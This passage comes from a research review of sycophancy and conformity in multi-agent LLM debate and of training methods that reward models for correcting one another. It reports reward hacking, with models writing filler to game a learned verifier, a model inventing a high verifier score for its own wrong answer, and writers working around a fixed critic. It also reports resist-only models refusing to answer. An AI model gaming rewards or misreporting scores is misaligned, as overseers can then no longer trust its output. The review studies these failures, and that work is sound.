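Ministral's failure on arithmetic looks different. Its copies abandoned right answers 70% of the time after reading their peers' responses, yet their agreement fell from 55.2% to 42.3%, whereas conformity would have raised it. Reading unrelated reasoning also reduced accuracy by 17 points, compared with 27.6 points in discussion. Much of the damage therefore seems to come from extra text disrupting the model's calculations, whatever the text is about. Training this model to be less agreeable would probably not help much.

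### How much is left after instability?

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates the causes of changed answers within a single model. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 exam questions, and the researchers kept 1,040 on which the copies disagreed. Each copy then answered again under three separate conditions: with no information from its peers, with their answers, and with their answers and reasoning. Every condition started from the same first answer, so the researchers could check whether a copy that switched after seeing its peers' answers would have switched anyway.

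A change counted as instability if it happened without peers. It counted as conformity if a copy kept its answer without peers but adopted a peer's answer when it saw only the peers' answers. A third category covers copies that adopted a peer's answer only when they also saw the reasoning.

| What it took to change the answer | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
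| Asking again, no peers | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Seeing peers' answers | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Seeing peers' reasoning as well | 166 | 146 | 175 |

Of the 5,200 first answers, 37% changed when the researchers simply asked again. Instability accounts for about half of the 913 harmful flips in the table, conformity for about a third, and reasoning for the remaining 18%. A study that counted every change after discussion as sycophancy would therefore greatly overestimate it.

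These categories don't fully separate instability from conformity. A copy that kept its answer once might still have changed it on another attempt. In a separate test on 198 science questions, repeated first answers to the same question differed 22.4% of the time. So some of the 29.3% of stable copies that Hao and colleagues count as conforming were probably just unstable.

Some of the instability may also come from the model yielding to the prompt. In the same test, 8.8% of answers changed when the researchers neutrally asked the model to answer again, but 16.7% changed when they asked it to reconsider. Asking a model to reconsider can suggest that its first answer was wrong, so the "no peers" condition may itself apply some pressure.

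Models also differ widely in how often they change their answers when asked again. On the main set of exam questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. The shares in the table are for GPT-4o, now an old model, and may not apply to others.

Discussion did not make GPT-4o's group decisions more accurate than reconsidering alone did. Over all 4,900 questions, the majority vote was right 76.2% of the time at first and 77.35% of the time after either reconsidering alone or reading peers' reasoning. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading peers' reasoning corrected 107 majority answers but made another 107 wrong, and it used 57% more tokens in total.

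### Counting peers or following arguments

Another experiment by Hao and colleagues varied how many of four peers gave the right answer. GPT-4o was right 14% of the time when one peer was right, 61% when two were, and 89% when three were. The right answer was available in all three cases, so the model seems to have relied heavily on how many peers supported an answer.

Deferring to peers is not always a mistake, because if peers are usually right and err independently, the number who agree on an answer is good evidence for it. Among copies that faced similar levels of support from their peers, 33% of those that started wrong adopted a right answer after seeing only their peers' answers, while 24% of those that started right adopted a wrong one. When the copies also saw their peers' reasoning, these figures rose to 40% and 32%. The reasoning made copies more likely to change in both directions,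 by about the same amount, and did little to help them tell good changes from bad ones.

Hao and colleagues tested what makes an argument persuasive by having a single peer defend a wrong answer in four ways. They selected 500 cases in which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead, so it was misled much more often than it would be in an ordinary discussion.

| What the peer gives with the wrong answer | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
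|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| A statement that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| General text that does not solve the problem | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| A plausible but wrong argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

General text made GPT-4o more likely to adopt the wrong answer and DeepSeek less likely. All three models adopted it most often when the peer gave a plausible argument specific to the question. These arguments were longer than the general text, which could explain part of the difference, but the models were apparently responding to more than the presence of an explanation. A model that accepts a specific argument because it can't find the flaw isn't necessarily being sycophantic.

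### The same flips without preference training

The usual explanation for harmful flips is RLHF, which developers apply after a model has learned to predict text. If RLHF is the cause, base models, which haven't gone through it, should resist their peers better. *Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2026) compared base and tuned versions of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

One experiment used multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly with at least 80% confidence when it saw no messages from peers. The model then saw messages in which three other models argued for the same wrong answer. Across four models and three kinds of pressure, the base version changed its answer at least as often as the tuned version in 10 of 12 comparisons. When the peers' messages were presented as the model's own earlier replies, Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer 92% of the time before tuning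 and 38% of the time after.

Mistral was the exception. Its base version flipped on about 58% of questions when named peers argued for the wrong answer, while its tuned version flipped on about 87% of a larger set. These flips therefore occur without preference training, which often reduces them but may increase them in some models.

One likely reason is that base models have learned to continue text plausibly. If a document quotes three sources that agree on an answer, the next line will usually give that answer too. This habit could cause the flips without any learned tendency to please. The models tested knew the answer and faced invented, unanimous opposition, so the result may not apply to an ordinary exchange between unsure models.

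Further tests on the tuned Llama 3.1 8B separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of how many sources agree. The flip rate was 76% when named peers argued persuasively and 30% when they gave deliberately poor reasons, so the quality of the arguments mattered. But when unnamed sources presented the same persuasive arguments, the rate was 36%, and it rose to 81% when the researchers added one sentence stating that all three agreed. When a single user insisted on the wrong answer, the rate was 44%.

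When one of the three peers argued for the right answer, the flip rate fell from 76% to 5%. It fell to 13% even when that peer gave no reasons, so most of the benefit came from breaking the peers' unanimity. Adding a dissenter is a promising remedy because it doesn't require a strong argument. But the model could already answer these questions correctly, and a dissenter may help much less when the model is uncertain or when no peer has the right answer.

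Kumarappan and Mujoo measured most of these rates from the models' internal states, not their written answers. They counted a flip when a model's internal state was closer to its usual state for the wrong answer than to its usual state for the right one. They also started the response for the model, so that the next word had to be an answer letter. In one calibrated test without this start, the flip rate under unanimous opposition was 68% instead of 80%.

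### Where in the model the answer changes

A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which updates an internal state. Kumarappan and Mujoo used a technique called activation patching to find where the peers' messages changed Llama's answer. They ran Llama on the same question with and without those messages, copied the internal state at one layer from the run without peers into the run with peers, and checked whether the right answer returned.

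The messages reduced the average probability of the right answer by 0.76. Copying the state at layers 10 to 12 recovered none of this loss. Copying it at layer 14 recovered about 38%, at layer 16 about 87%, and at layer 18 or later about 97%. The change therefore happens mostly between layers 14 and 18 of the model's 32. Mistral showed almost the same pattern.

The recovery starts at layer 14, which suggests that peers affect how the model works out its answer, rather than just making it replace a correct answer at the last moment to be polite. The near-complete recovery at later layers is less informative, because a state copied after the model has settled on an answer carries that answer with it.

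Within these layers, the effect came through attention, the mechanism that brings in information from earlier text. Kumarappan and Mujoo also found internal features that weakened or strengthened when peers were present. Restoring the weakened features reduced the probability of the chosen wrong answer by 15.6 points, while suppressing the strengthened ones reduced it by only 2.3 points. They conclude that pressure mainly suppresses the model's normal reasoning and doesn't activate a separate sycophancy mechanism. However, restoring the weakened features raised the probability of the right answer by less than 2 points, so the weakening of these features can't be the whole explanation.

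### Agreeing in words but not in answers

Models can also express agreement without changing their answers. Qian had groups of two or three recent models discuss 50 political and social questions, with instructions to be friendly, neutral or hostile. In each reply, the model rated how much it agreed with the previous speaker and chose one of the available opinions.

The instructions strongly affected the ratings. Models reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies under friendly instructions and in 10% to 19% under hostile ones, depending on the group. Yet in 92% to 97% of comparisons, the model ended the discussion with the opinion it had chosen at the start.

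The rare changes were concentrated in two-model discussions where a peer mildly disagreed with a model and the model then reported strong agreement with that peer. The model changed its opinion in 55% to 100% of these cases, compared with at most 3% when it responded with mild disagreement. Strong agreement with a critic therefore often indicates a change of opinion, but most agreement in these discussions did not involve one.

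Models can also become less committed to their reasons without changing their choice. After criticism, Qwen3.8-27B often went from completely agreeing with its earlier explanation to mostly agreeing with it, while the probability of its chosen option hardly changed. These findings are another reason to be cautious about sycophancy scores based on the wording of a discussion.

Models give up factual answers easily but hold firmly to their opinions, which is less surprising given how the two kinds of question differ. On a factual question, a peer's answer is evidence about something outside the discussion, and an argument can expose a mistake. An opinion question has no correct answer to converge on, so keeping an opinion is neither a success nor a failure. Learning that another model disagrees need not give a model any reason to change its own opinion.

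The type of question may not explain the whole difference. Qian used newer models than the other studies, and each model stated its choice in the same response as its argument, which may have encouraged consistency. Models that start with the same opinion also have no reason to change it. A fair comparison would test the same models on factual and opinion questions in the same format.

### Warnings and reputations

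A developer could warn a model that its peers' messages may be misleading. Kumarappan and Mujoo tried five such warnings. The best one told Llama to be sceptical of claims about what other models or sources had said, and to verify them with its own reasoning. This reduced the flip rate under pressure from three named peers from 76% to 11%. But when the prompt asserted the wrong answer without mentioning a source, the same warning reduced the rate only from 64% to 50%. The peers in this test were always wrong, so ignoring them could only help.

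Another approach is to tell models which peers to trust. In *Too Polite to Disagree*, Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues (2026) had a user assert a wrong answer to six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The models decided over five rounds whether the user was correct, seeing only one another's verdicts. In some discussions, they also saw their peers ranked by how readily each had endorsed users' wrong claims in earlier tests.

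The ranking raised the accuracy of the final majority by 10.5 percentage points, and by 14 points on subjects that the researchers had not used to calculate it. The smallest Llama model gained 22 points. Without a ranking, accuracy fell during the discussion. The ranking shifted some influence from the smaller Llama models to the more reliable Qwen models.

These gains probably overstate how well the models learned whom to trust. The user was wrong in every test, so a model could score 100% by always disagreeing. The text explaining the ranking referred to the user's "incorrect stance", which may have revealed the answer. Random rankings also made models less likely to endorse the user's claim, though generally by less than the real ones, so part of the benefit came from the warning. A test in which users were sometimes right would show whether the ranking helps models tell right claims from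 wrong ones or only makes them disagree more. The experiment measured deference to a user, and a ranking might work differently when the pressure comes only from peers.

Pitre, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2025) argue in *CONSENSAGENT* that models which echo one another waste computation, because they need more rounds to reach a consensus. Their method adjusts the prompts during a discussion in response to how the models interact. It was significantly more accurate than single-model and discussion baselines on six reasoning benchmarks with three models.

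Hao and colleagues show that a prompt encouraging independence can go wrong when nothing indicates who is right. They first used the answer key to find copies that had started with a right answer, then gave the prompt to those most at risk of abandoning it. Harmful flips fell by 13.6 percentage points and accuracy rose by 14.6 points. But a developer with the key would not need the discussion, so they also tried a version that didn't use the key.

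In that version, they used only information available before the discussion to predict which copies were likely to adopt a peer's answer. They could do this fairly well, but they couldn't predict whether the change would be for the better. Among the 20% of copies most likely to change, the prompt reduced harmful flips by 1.4 points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no detectable effect on accuracy. To do better, a developer would need a way to check answers, either during the discussion or while training models to resist bad arguments and accept good ones.

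## Can models be rewarded for correcting and persuading each other?

A developer who can check answers during training can reward the changes that discussion is supposed to produce. Park and colleagues do this in MAPoRL, a method that has several models discuss a question and trains all of them with reinforcement learning. These rewards change the models' weights, whereas Wynn and colleagues only described payoffs in a prompt.

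### How MAPoRL scores a discussion

The scores come from a verifier, a language model that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. To train it, Park and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each of 7,463 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, labeled them using the known answers, and kept 20 right and 20 wrong solutions per problem. They did the same on a smaller scale for 10,000 questions from ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another. If a score above 0.5 counts as "right", the verifier correctly classifies 91% of the mathematics solutions and 92% of the ANLI answers. Because it is a learned substitute for an answer key, models can get high scores for wrong answers.

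At first, the models exploited the reward. Some wrote very short answers, repeated the same few words or added text after the final answer. On the ANLI benchmark, they wrote meaningless filler to reach the minimum length. Park and colleagues added a penalty or an extra check for each trick, which made these cases much rarer.

The main reward in the paper is "influence-aware". It combines the verifier's score for a model's own answer with the scores of everything the group writes afterwards:

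*R* = (*V*₀ + *γV*₁ + *γ*²*V*₂ + …) / (1 + *γ* + *γ*² + …)

Here *V*₀ is the score of the model's answer, *V*₁ is the average score of all the models' answers one turn later, *V*₂ is the average two turns later, and *γ* is a discount between 0 and 1 that gives later turns less weight.

Suppose *γ* is 1 and two turns remain. A model gives a wrong answer that scores 0.2 but contains a useful calculation, and the group's average scores in the next two turns are 0.7 and 0.9. The model's reward is (0.2 + 0.7 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.6. Another model gives a right answer that scores 0.9 but explains it so confusingly that the averages drop to 0.4 and 0.3. Its reward is 0.53. The paper also defines a version that counts only a model's own later scores. That version appears in the list of training settings, so the published results may not come from the influence-aware version.

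One transcript shows how a wrong answer can be useful. A serum makes a person grow an arm every three days and a leg every five days, and the question is how many limbs grow in fifteen days. Three copies of a model answered 2, 12 and 4. Two of them had correctly worked out five arms and three legs but had not added them. After reading these first answers, all three trained copies gave the correct answer, 8, in the second turn, while untrained copies were still wrong.

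Park and colleagues use a simple game to explain why they train the models together. In each of two turns, a model can contribute a partial idea, worth, say, 0.3, or give its own best answer, worth 0.5. If both models contribute ideas in the first turn, each earns 1 in the second. Over both turns, a model that starts by contributing earns 1.3 if its partner does the same and 0.8 if it doesn't, while a model that gives its own best answer both times earns 1. A model should therefore contribute only if its partner does so at least 40% of the time, so training it against a fixed, unhelpful partner would teach it not to collaborate.

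### Four bonuses for changing answers

Park and colleagues also tested four bonuses added to the verifier's score. Two, *α*₀ and *α*₁, depend on how a model revises its own answer, while *β*₀ and *β*₁ depend on how the majority answer changes after the model speaks.

| Bonus | What earns it | What costs the same amount |
|---|---|---|
| *α*₀ | Going from wrong to right when the majority is wrong | Going from right to wrong when the majority is wrong |
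| *α*₁ | Going from wrong to right when the majority is right | Going from right to wrong when the majority is right |
| *β*₀ | Giving a wrong answer, after which the majority goes from wrong to right | Giving a wrong answer, after which the majority goes from right to wrong |
| *β*₁ | Giving a right answer, after which the majority goes from wrong to right | Giving a right answer, after which the majority goes from right to wrong |

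Suppose three models discuss a question for three turns, and the right answer is A. The majority answer changes from B to A in the second turn. This example counts the majority over all three models because a model's two peers can split evenly.

| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Bonus for revising | Bonus for influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | A | A | A | None | *β*₁ |
| Model 2 | B | A | A | *α*₀ | *β*₀ |
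| Model 3 | B | B | A | *α*₁ | *β*₀ |

If each bonus is worth 2, Model 1 earns 2 and the others earn 4 each, although Model 1 was right throughout. Model 3 even earns *β*₀ for a change it may have argued against, because the influence bonuses depend on what happened after a model spoke, whether or not the model caused it.

When *α*₀ and *α*₁ are equal, a model's revision bonuses add up to the size of one bonus times the change in correctness (1 for right, 0 for wrong) from its first answer to its final one. A model therefore can't gain by switching back and forth, but it can gain by starting with a wrong answer and correcting it later. In their main experiment, Park and colleagues trained only the second and third turns, so the model couldn't learn to start with a wrong answer for this purpose.

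The penalties apply most clearly to a discussion between two models, where "the majority" is the other model. A model that persuades its partner to abandon a right answer loses *β*₀, and the partner loses *α*₀. In a group of three where two models already hold the wrong answer, persuading the third to adopt it doesn't change the majority, so only the third model loses a bonus.

### What the training achieved

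In their main experiments, Park and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini, a small and now outdated model, in two-model discussions and tested it in groups of three. Without training, more turns did not improve the group's answers, even when the models had twice the space to write. The trained models' accuracy rose from turn to turn on both GSM8K and ANLI.

They also tested each trained model on the task it had not practised.

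| Test and training | First vote | After turn 2 | After turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, untrained | 67.7% | 68.8% | 64.0% |
| GSM8K, trained on ANLI | 67.7% | 71.2% | 72.0% |
| ANLI, untrained | 48.2% | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| ANLI, trained on GSM8K | 48.2% | 49.9% | 50.7% |

The eight-point lead on GSM8K comes from trained models gaining 4.3 points over their first vote and untrained models losing 3.7. On ANLI, trained models gained only 2.5 points over their first vote, or about 30 of 1,200 questions, so chance could explain much of the gain.

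Training did not make the models better at answering alone. The original model solved 60.9% of the GSM8K problems by itself, and the versions trained for the second and third turns solved 60.4% and 61.1%. The differences on ANLI were equally small. Park and colleagues conclude that the models learned a general ability to collaborate.

Another possible explanation is that the trained models merely learned to trust high verifier scores. In the paper's prompts, each model sees the verifier's score for its own previous answer and for every peer's, along with a note that the scores are generally reliable. Untrained models can misuse these scores. In the serum discussion, one copy invented a score of 0.932 for its own wrong answer, which the verifier had scored at 0.13. A model that had only learned to trust high scores would do better in discussions on any subject with a good verifier, but no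 better when answering alone. Testing the trained models with the scores hidden would show how much they had learned about judging arguments.

Training a model to imitate good discussions made it less accurate. Park and colleagues generated 12,800 discussions with untrained models, selected 1,280 that ended with the right answer and scored well, and trained a model to reproduce them. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell to 57.8% after the second turn and 52.5% after the third, about 11 points below the untrained model both times. The sample may have been too small. Imitation also gives equal weight to everything in a successful transcript, including mistakes the group later overcame.

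### Did rewarding persuasion help?

Park and colleagues tested the bonuses separately by setting one at a time to 2 in two-turn discussions and counting how often answers changed in each direction. They conclude that rewarding models for persuading others when right did not improve outcomes, but rewarding "constructive influence" from wrong answers helped substantially.

These conclusions depend on which columns of the results one compares. The paper defines one difference for cases where the majority is right and another for cases where it is wrong, but the headings for the two appear to be swapped in both tables. Park and colleagues follow the definitions when discussing the *α* bonuses, but the printed headings when discussing the *β* bonuses. The table below shows each difference recalculated from the raw shares, as changes from wrong to right minus changes from right to wrong. For the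 *β* bonuses, "right" and "wrong" in the column headings refer to the model's own answer.

| Bonus | Net change when the majority (*α*) or own answer (*β*) is right | Net change when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None (*α* test) | +17.57% | +6.81% |
| *α*₁ | +19.24% | +7.38% |
| *α*₀ | +17.72% | +6.78% |
| None (*β* test) | +1.51% | −2.27% |
| *β*₁ | +1.61% | −2.30% |
| *β*₀ | +1.77% | −1.99% |

The clearest result is for *α*₁, which improved its target by 1.67 percentage points by preventing harmful changes. Changes from a right answer to a wrong one when the majority was right fell from 5.29% to 2.70%, while helpful changes also fell slightly. The reported 2.57% improvement from *α*₀ disappears when the baseline is corrected from 6.61% to the 6.81% given by the raw figures.

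For *β*₁, the reported decline of 1.3% becomes a gain of 0.10 percentage points, or about one case in a thousand. This gain depends on correcting an apparent misprint in the table. The *β*₁ row gives the share of changes from right to wrong as 0.0686, but the difference printed in the same row fits only if the share is about 0.0069. If 0.0686 were correct, rewarding persuasion would have done serious damage.

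The improvement from *β*₀ is 0.28 points on its own target, and it seems to reflect mostly a drop in changes of every kind rather than constructive influence. All four kinds of change became rarer, and their total fell from 9.7% to 7.2%. Helpful changes fell by about 1 point and harmful ones by about 1.5.

Rewarding agreement with a correct majority probably reduced harmful flips in this small model, but the data don't show whether rewarding truthful persuasion helps or hurts. Park and colleagues describe the accuracy added by all four bonuses together as modest, so most of MAPoRL's benefit seems to come from the verifier's score.

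### Teaching a model when to yield

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* describes an earlier method from 2024, also tested on models now out of date. Two small models discussed trivia questions with known answers. At each turn, a model wrote several alternative replies. When persuading, it argued from logic, emotion or authority. When responding, it wrote one reply that accepted the other model's view and one that resisted it. Each reply started its own branch, so the discussion formed a tree.

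A reply gets 1 point for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, plus the scores of all its continuations. In the paper's example, a model correctly says that Shirley Bassey recorded three James Bond themes, and its partner suggests Paul McCartney. If the model insists on Bassey, it gets 1 point, and two of the three continuations are also right, for a total of 3. If it gives in, the discussion ends and it gets 0. The researchers then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring reply in each pair.

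Summing the scores can favor wrongly holding out over accepting a right answer. Agreement ends a branch, so accepting scores only 1. Wrongly holding out scores 0 at first but can lead to several right continuations, whose scores may add up to more. The pairs contained more examples of resistance than of acceptance, and the researchers balanced them before training.

They also trained versions on only one kind of example. They tested each model in discussions where it should either keep its correct answer or adopt its partner's correct one. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B.

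| Training | Keeps a right answer | Adopts a right answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Accepting only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Models that learned only to resist persuasion became nearly impossible to correct, and in some runs they refused to answer at all. Such a model can still look best on tests that contain only bad arguments. The resist-only model accepted misinformation 15.1% of the time, compared with 22.7% for the balanced model and 60.8% for the untrained one.

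Balanced training also improved teamwork. When the 70B model discussed trivia with the 8B version, their average accuracy afterwards was 74.8% if the smaller model spoke first and 68.7% if the larger one did. The first speaker is also the first to read and respond to its partner's answer, so the larger model was more exposed to the smaller one's mistakes when it spoke first. After balanced training of the larger model, accuracy rose to 75.1% and 73.2%, respectively.

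To find out how a trained model decides whether to change its answer, the researchers tried to predict when the 8B version would do so. They reached 96% accuracy using the probabilities the model gave to its own answer and to the alternative. Including how confident the partner sounded did not significantly improve the prediction. The model had apparently learned to choose the answer to which it gave the higher probability. That protects it from pressure unsupported by reasons, but it will also resist correction if it gives a common misconception a higher probability than the truth.

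### Training a model on its own disagreements

*Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for correct answers and gives no bonus for persuasion. The model writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem, and a program gives each +1 or −1 by checking the final answer. The method then picks two of the solutions. In one version, these are solutions with the most common and second most common answers. The model is shown one as its own earlier reply and the other as another agent's. It has to find where the two conflict, criticise the errors and either defend its answer or switch. Its new solutions are scored the same way, and training uses both sets of scores.

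Liu and colleagues base this on Choi and colleagues' theorem, in which reading peers' answers leaves a model's average belief unchanged. They add what they call private critique, the model's own assessment of the arguments. If *p* is the model's belief in the right answer, its expected belief after the next round is

*p* + *δ* / (*S* + *C*),

where *S* is the total of the model's counts so far and *C* is the amount the round adds. The critique's advantage, *δ*, is the weight it gives the right answer minus the weight it would give by simply repeating the model's current belief.

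Suppose a model has counts of 2 for the right answer and 1 for a wrong one, and a round adds one count from a peer with the same belief and one from the critique. If the critique supports the right answer 90% of the time, *δ* is 0.9 − 0.667 = 0.233, and the belief rises from 66.7% to 66.7% + 0.233 / 5, or 71.3%. If it supports the right answer only half the time, the belief falls to 63.3%. The gains shrink as the counts grow, so by the tenth round a *δ* of 0.233 would add only about one percentage point.

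The table shows average accuracy on four sets of competition mathematics problems, before and after one round of discussion among five copies of each model. The comparison models had the same kind of training on checked answers but were not trained on disagreements.

| Model | Ordinary training | Self-debate training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.8% → 33.6% | 34.1% → 35.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.8% → 52.9% | 54.2% → 57.7% |
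| Qwen3-8B | 54.2% → 53.6% | 56.7% → 61.6% |

Self-debate training raised Qwen3-8B's final accuracy by 8 points, of which 2.5 came from better first answers and 5.5 from better use of the discussion. A Qwen3-4B model trained on self-debate also beat a comparison model after discussion, by 55.8% to 52.9%, despite having had less training, so extra training doesn't explain the improvement.

After one round of debate, copies of the ordinary Qwen3-4B had changed 5.3% of their answers from wrong to right and 3.3% from right to wrong. After self-debate training, the figures were 9.4% and 2.2%. Models can therefore get better at accepting corrections without a persuasion bonus.

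Discussion may still not be the best use of such a model. In separate tests of the self-debate version of Qwen3-8B, a plain vote averaged 65.0%, compared with 61.6% after discussion. The comparison is uneven because the vote used 32 samples on three benchmarks and 4 on the fourth, while discussion used ten responses. Still, part of the gain from discussion might come from sampling more responses.

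Most of the improvement came from small sets of hard problems. On MATH500, a set of 500 easier problems, one round of discussion added only 0.2 points with Qwen3-8B, and Qwen3-4B got worse. In one example, four of five copies correctly simplified an expression to 2*k* + 2, while the fifth gave only the coefficient, 2. Over the next two rounds, more copies switched to the wrong answer. Wrong solutions in the first round averaged about 7,100 tokens and right ones about 2,200, so Liu and colleagues suspect that the long wrong solutions dominated what the copies read.

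The critique skill transferred only weakly. On four tests of common sense, preferences and medicine, discussion lowered ordinary models' scores by an average of 1.2 points and raised the self-debate models' scores by 0.2 or 0.5, depending on how the method had picked the pairs. Summaries of news articles matched the reference versions less closely after each round of discussion, with or without self-debate training.

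### Letting an outside check settle the dispute

A final answer in competition mathematics is easy to check, but a biography contains dozens of claims and a program may have countless edge cases. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a critic to find the one claim or case most likely to be wrong, and an outside validator checks only that point. If the fault is real, the critic earns 1 and the writer 0; otherwise the rewards are reversed.

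The idea works because a text is free of errors only if it passes the check it is most likely to fail. Suppose a biography has 30 claims, three of them false. A critic that checks one claim at random finds a false one only 10% of the time, while a critic that always picks a false claim finds an error with a single check.

The game is zero-sum, as in judged debate, but this critic has no judge to convince, unlike the critic that Kenton and colleagues rewarded for correct verdicts. This critic earns nothing for a false accusation. For biographies, the validator first confirms that the disputed claim appears in the sentence the critic names, so the critic can't invent one. It then checks the claim against Wikipedia. For programs, the critic supplies an input, and the validator compares the program's output with that of a reference solution.

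One program was supposed to resize a drawing canvas. The untrained critic suggested resizing an empty canvas, which revealed no problem. The trained critic suggested enlarging a canvas that already contained a drawing, and the program erased the drawing.

Wu and colleagues tested RLAC on eight-sentence biographies written by Qwen3-8B. Training with RLAC raised the share of correct claims from 65.3% to 88.9%, compared with 86.7% for a method that checked every claim. RLAC needed about 77,000 checks, and the other method needed about 439,000. The biographies also gained a few correct claims on average, so the improvement did not come just from making fewer claims.

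The gains on programming were smaller. Average scores rose from 50.8% to 53.2% for one version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 55.1% to 56.6% for another. A method that rewarded passing ordinary tests used about eleven times as many training problems and reached 52.3% and 55.9%.

Keeping the critic fixed made the method easier to exploit. With a smaller writer, Qwen3-4B, 82.5% of claims were correct after training with a fixed critic, compared with 81.7% with a learning critic. But the number of correct claims per biography fell from 19.6 before training to 17.8 with the fixed critic, while it rose to 21.6 with the learning critic. In programming, the share of the fixed critic's test cases that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% as the writer learned to work around the critic's habits. The share stayed above 39% with a learning critic.

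### What the rewards reinforce when the check is wrong

In all four methods, something outside the conversation determines which answers are right. Persuasion-balanced training and self-debate use answer keys, MAPoRL uses a verifier trained on known answers, and RLAC uses Wikipedia or a reference program. None shows that models can learn to favour the truth from rewards for persuasion alone.

Suppose the right answer is A, but the label says B. MAPoRL's bonuses would then reward the following.

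| Bonus | What earns it |
|---|---|
| *α*₀ | Abandoning a majority that correctly answers A |
| *α*₁ | Giving up A to join a mistaken majority |
| *β*₀ | Answering A, after which the majority moves from A to B |
| *β*₁ | Answering B, after which the majority moves from A to B |

On such questions, *α*₁ rewards conformity to an error and *β*₁ rewards misleading persuasion. With *β*₀, a model could benefit from defending the truth so badly that others abandon it. The penalties also reverse, so a model that corrects the group loses reward. The other methods fail in similar ways. Persuasion-balanced training would teach a model to resist the right answer, and self-debate would push its critique towards the wrong answer. RLAC would reward the critic for attacking a true claim, and the writer would learn to leave that claim out.

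Occasional random label errors do less damage. If the label is wrong a fraction *e* of the time, a change from wrong to right earns the bonus with probability 1 − *e* and an equal penalty with probability *e*, which averages to 1 − 2*e* times the bonus. With MAPoRL's 9% error rate on mathematics, the average is 82% of the full bonus, so the incentive still favours correct answers.

Wu and colleagues tested the extreme case by replacing their validator's results with random labels. After training, 60.7% of the writer's claims were correct, slightly below the untrained model's 61.9%. The writer learned nothing useful from the random labels, but they also didn't consistently reward any particular falsehood.

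Systematic errors are more dangerous, as they are with judges, and MAPoRL may be vulnerable to them because its verifier can miss the same errors its debaters make. Park and colleagues found that a verifier learned properly only when they built it on the same base model that produced its training solutions. In one of their transcripts, two models correctly worked out that a flag had eight rows of five stars, using nearly the same calculation, but the verifier scored one solution at 0.903 and the other at 0.224. It gave 0.312 to an untrained model's wrong answer of 24 rows.

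## What happens when agreement is rewarded or debaters collude?

When models are rewarded for agreeing, their own answers determine which answer earns the reward, so training can strengthen an error while the reward keeps rising. An answer key can also be wrong, but it at least ties the reward to something outside the conversation.

### Paying for the majority answer

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model earns a reward whenever it matches the majority of three samples. If the model is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If it is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 35.2% of the time, and training pushes the model towards the wrong answer. More samples make the majority even less accurate, and with fifteen it is right about 21% of the time.

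He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove that this kind of training ends with the model always giving the answer that led at the start. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and "unsupervised" means without an answer key.) If *p* is the probability of the leading answer, one update can raise it at most to

*p*′ = *kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*),

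where *k* is greater than 1 and depends on how tightly training holds the model to its previous version. Each update can therefore multiply the odds of the leading answer by up to *k*. If *k* is 2, an answer that starts at 60% can rise to 75%, then 86%, then 92%, whether it is right or wrong. The proof assumes that the lead never changes hands, which is most plausible with many samples.

In one experiment, He and colleagues trained a small model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a related reward for confident answers. On 22 problems, the model only became more certain of the answer it already preferred. On the other three it changed its answer, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

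They also trained the model on about 17,000 problems with a majority reward. At first it did as well as a model trained on the answer key, but then its accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Better settings delayed the decline to around 1,000 training steps but did not prevent it. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) links a similar collapse to wrong majority answers, whose share grew before accuracy dropped. Training stayed stable when the researchers excluded these answers.

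When answers are rewarded for matching the majority, the usual way of calculating rewards increases the pressure on dissenters. Many training methods subtract the group's average reward and then divide by the standard deviation. If 9 of 16 answers match the majority, each of them gets a score of +0.88 and each dissenter gets −1.13. If 15 match, they get +0.26 each and the lone dissenter gets −3.87. *JURY-RL* (2026) shows that the penalty grows without limit as the group approaches unanimity. A single correct answer among fifteen wrong ones therefore gets the largest penalty.

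A weak majority can also give a few matching mistakes a large effect. If the most common answer appears only 4 times in 16, each copy of it gets +1.73. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes giving no positive reward unless one answer is clearly ahead. That would filter out accidental majorities but not a misconception that most samples share.

Overall statistics can hide these errors. *TRUER* (2026) compared majority rewards with the answer key while a small model trained on 500 mathematics problems. Late in training, 82% of the reward errors were wrong answers that got rewarded, and the other 18% were right answers that went unrewarded. The rewards still looked fairly accurate overall because wrong answers outside the majority correctly received nothing.

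### Do wrong votes cancel out?

Majority rewards often work better than this account suggests. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that the account goes wrong by treating each question separately. A training step combines hundreds of questions into one change to the model's weights. They found that a question contributed less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong majority does little damage if the errors on other questions push the weights in unrelated directions.

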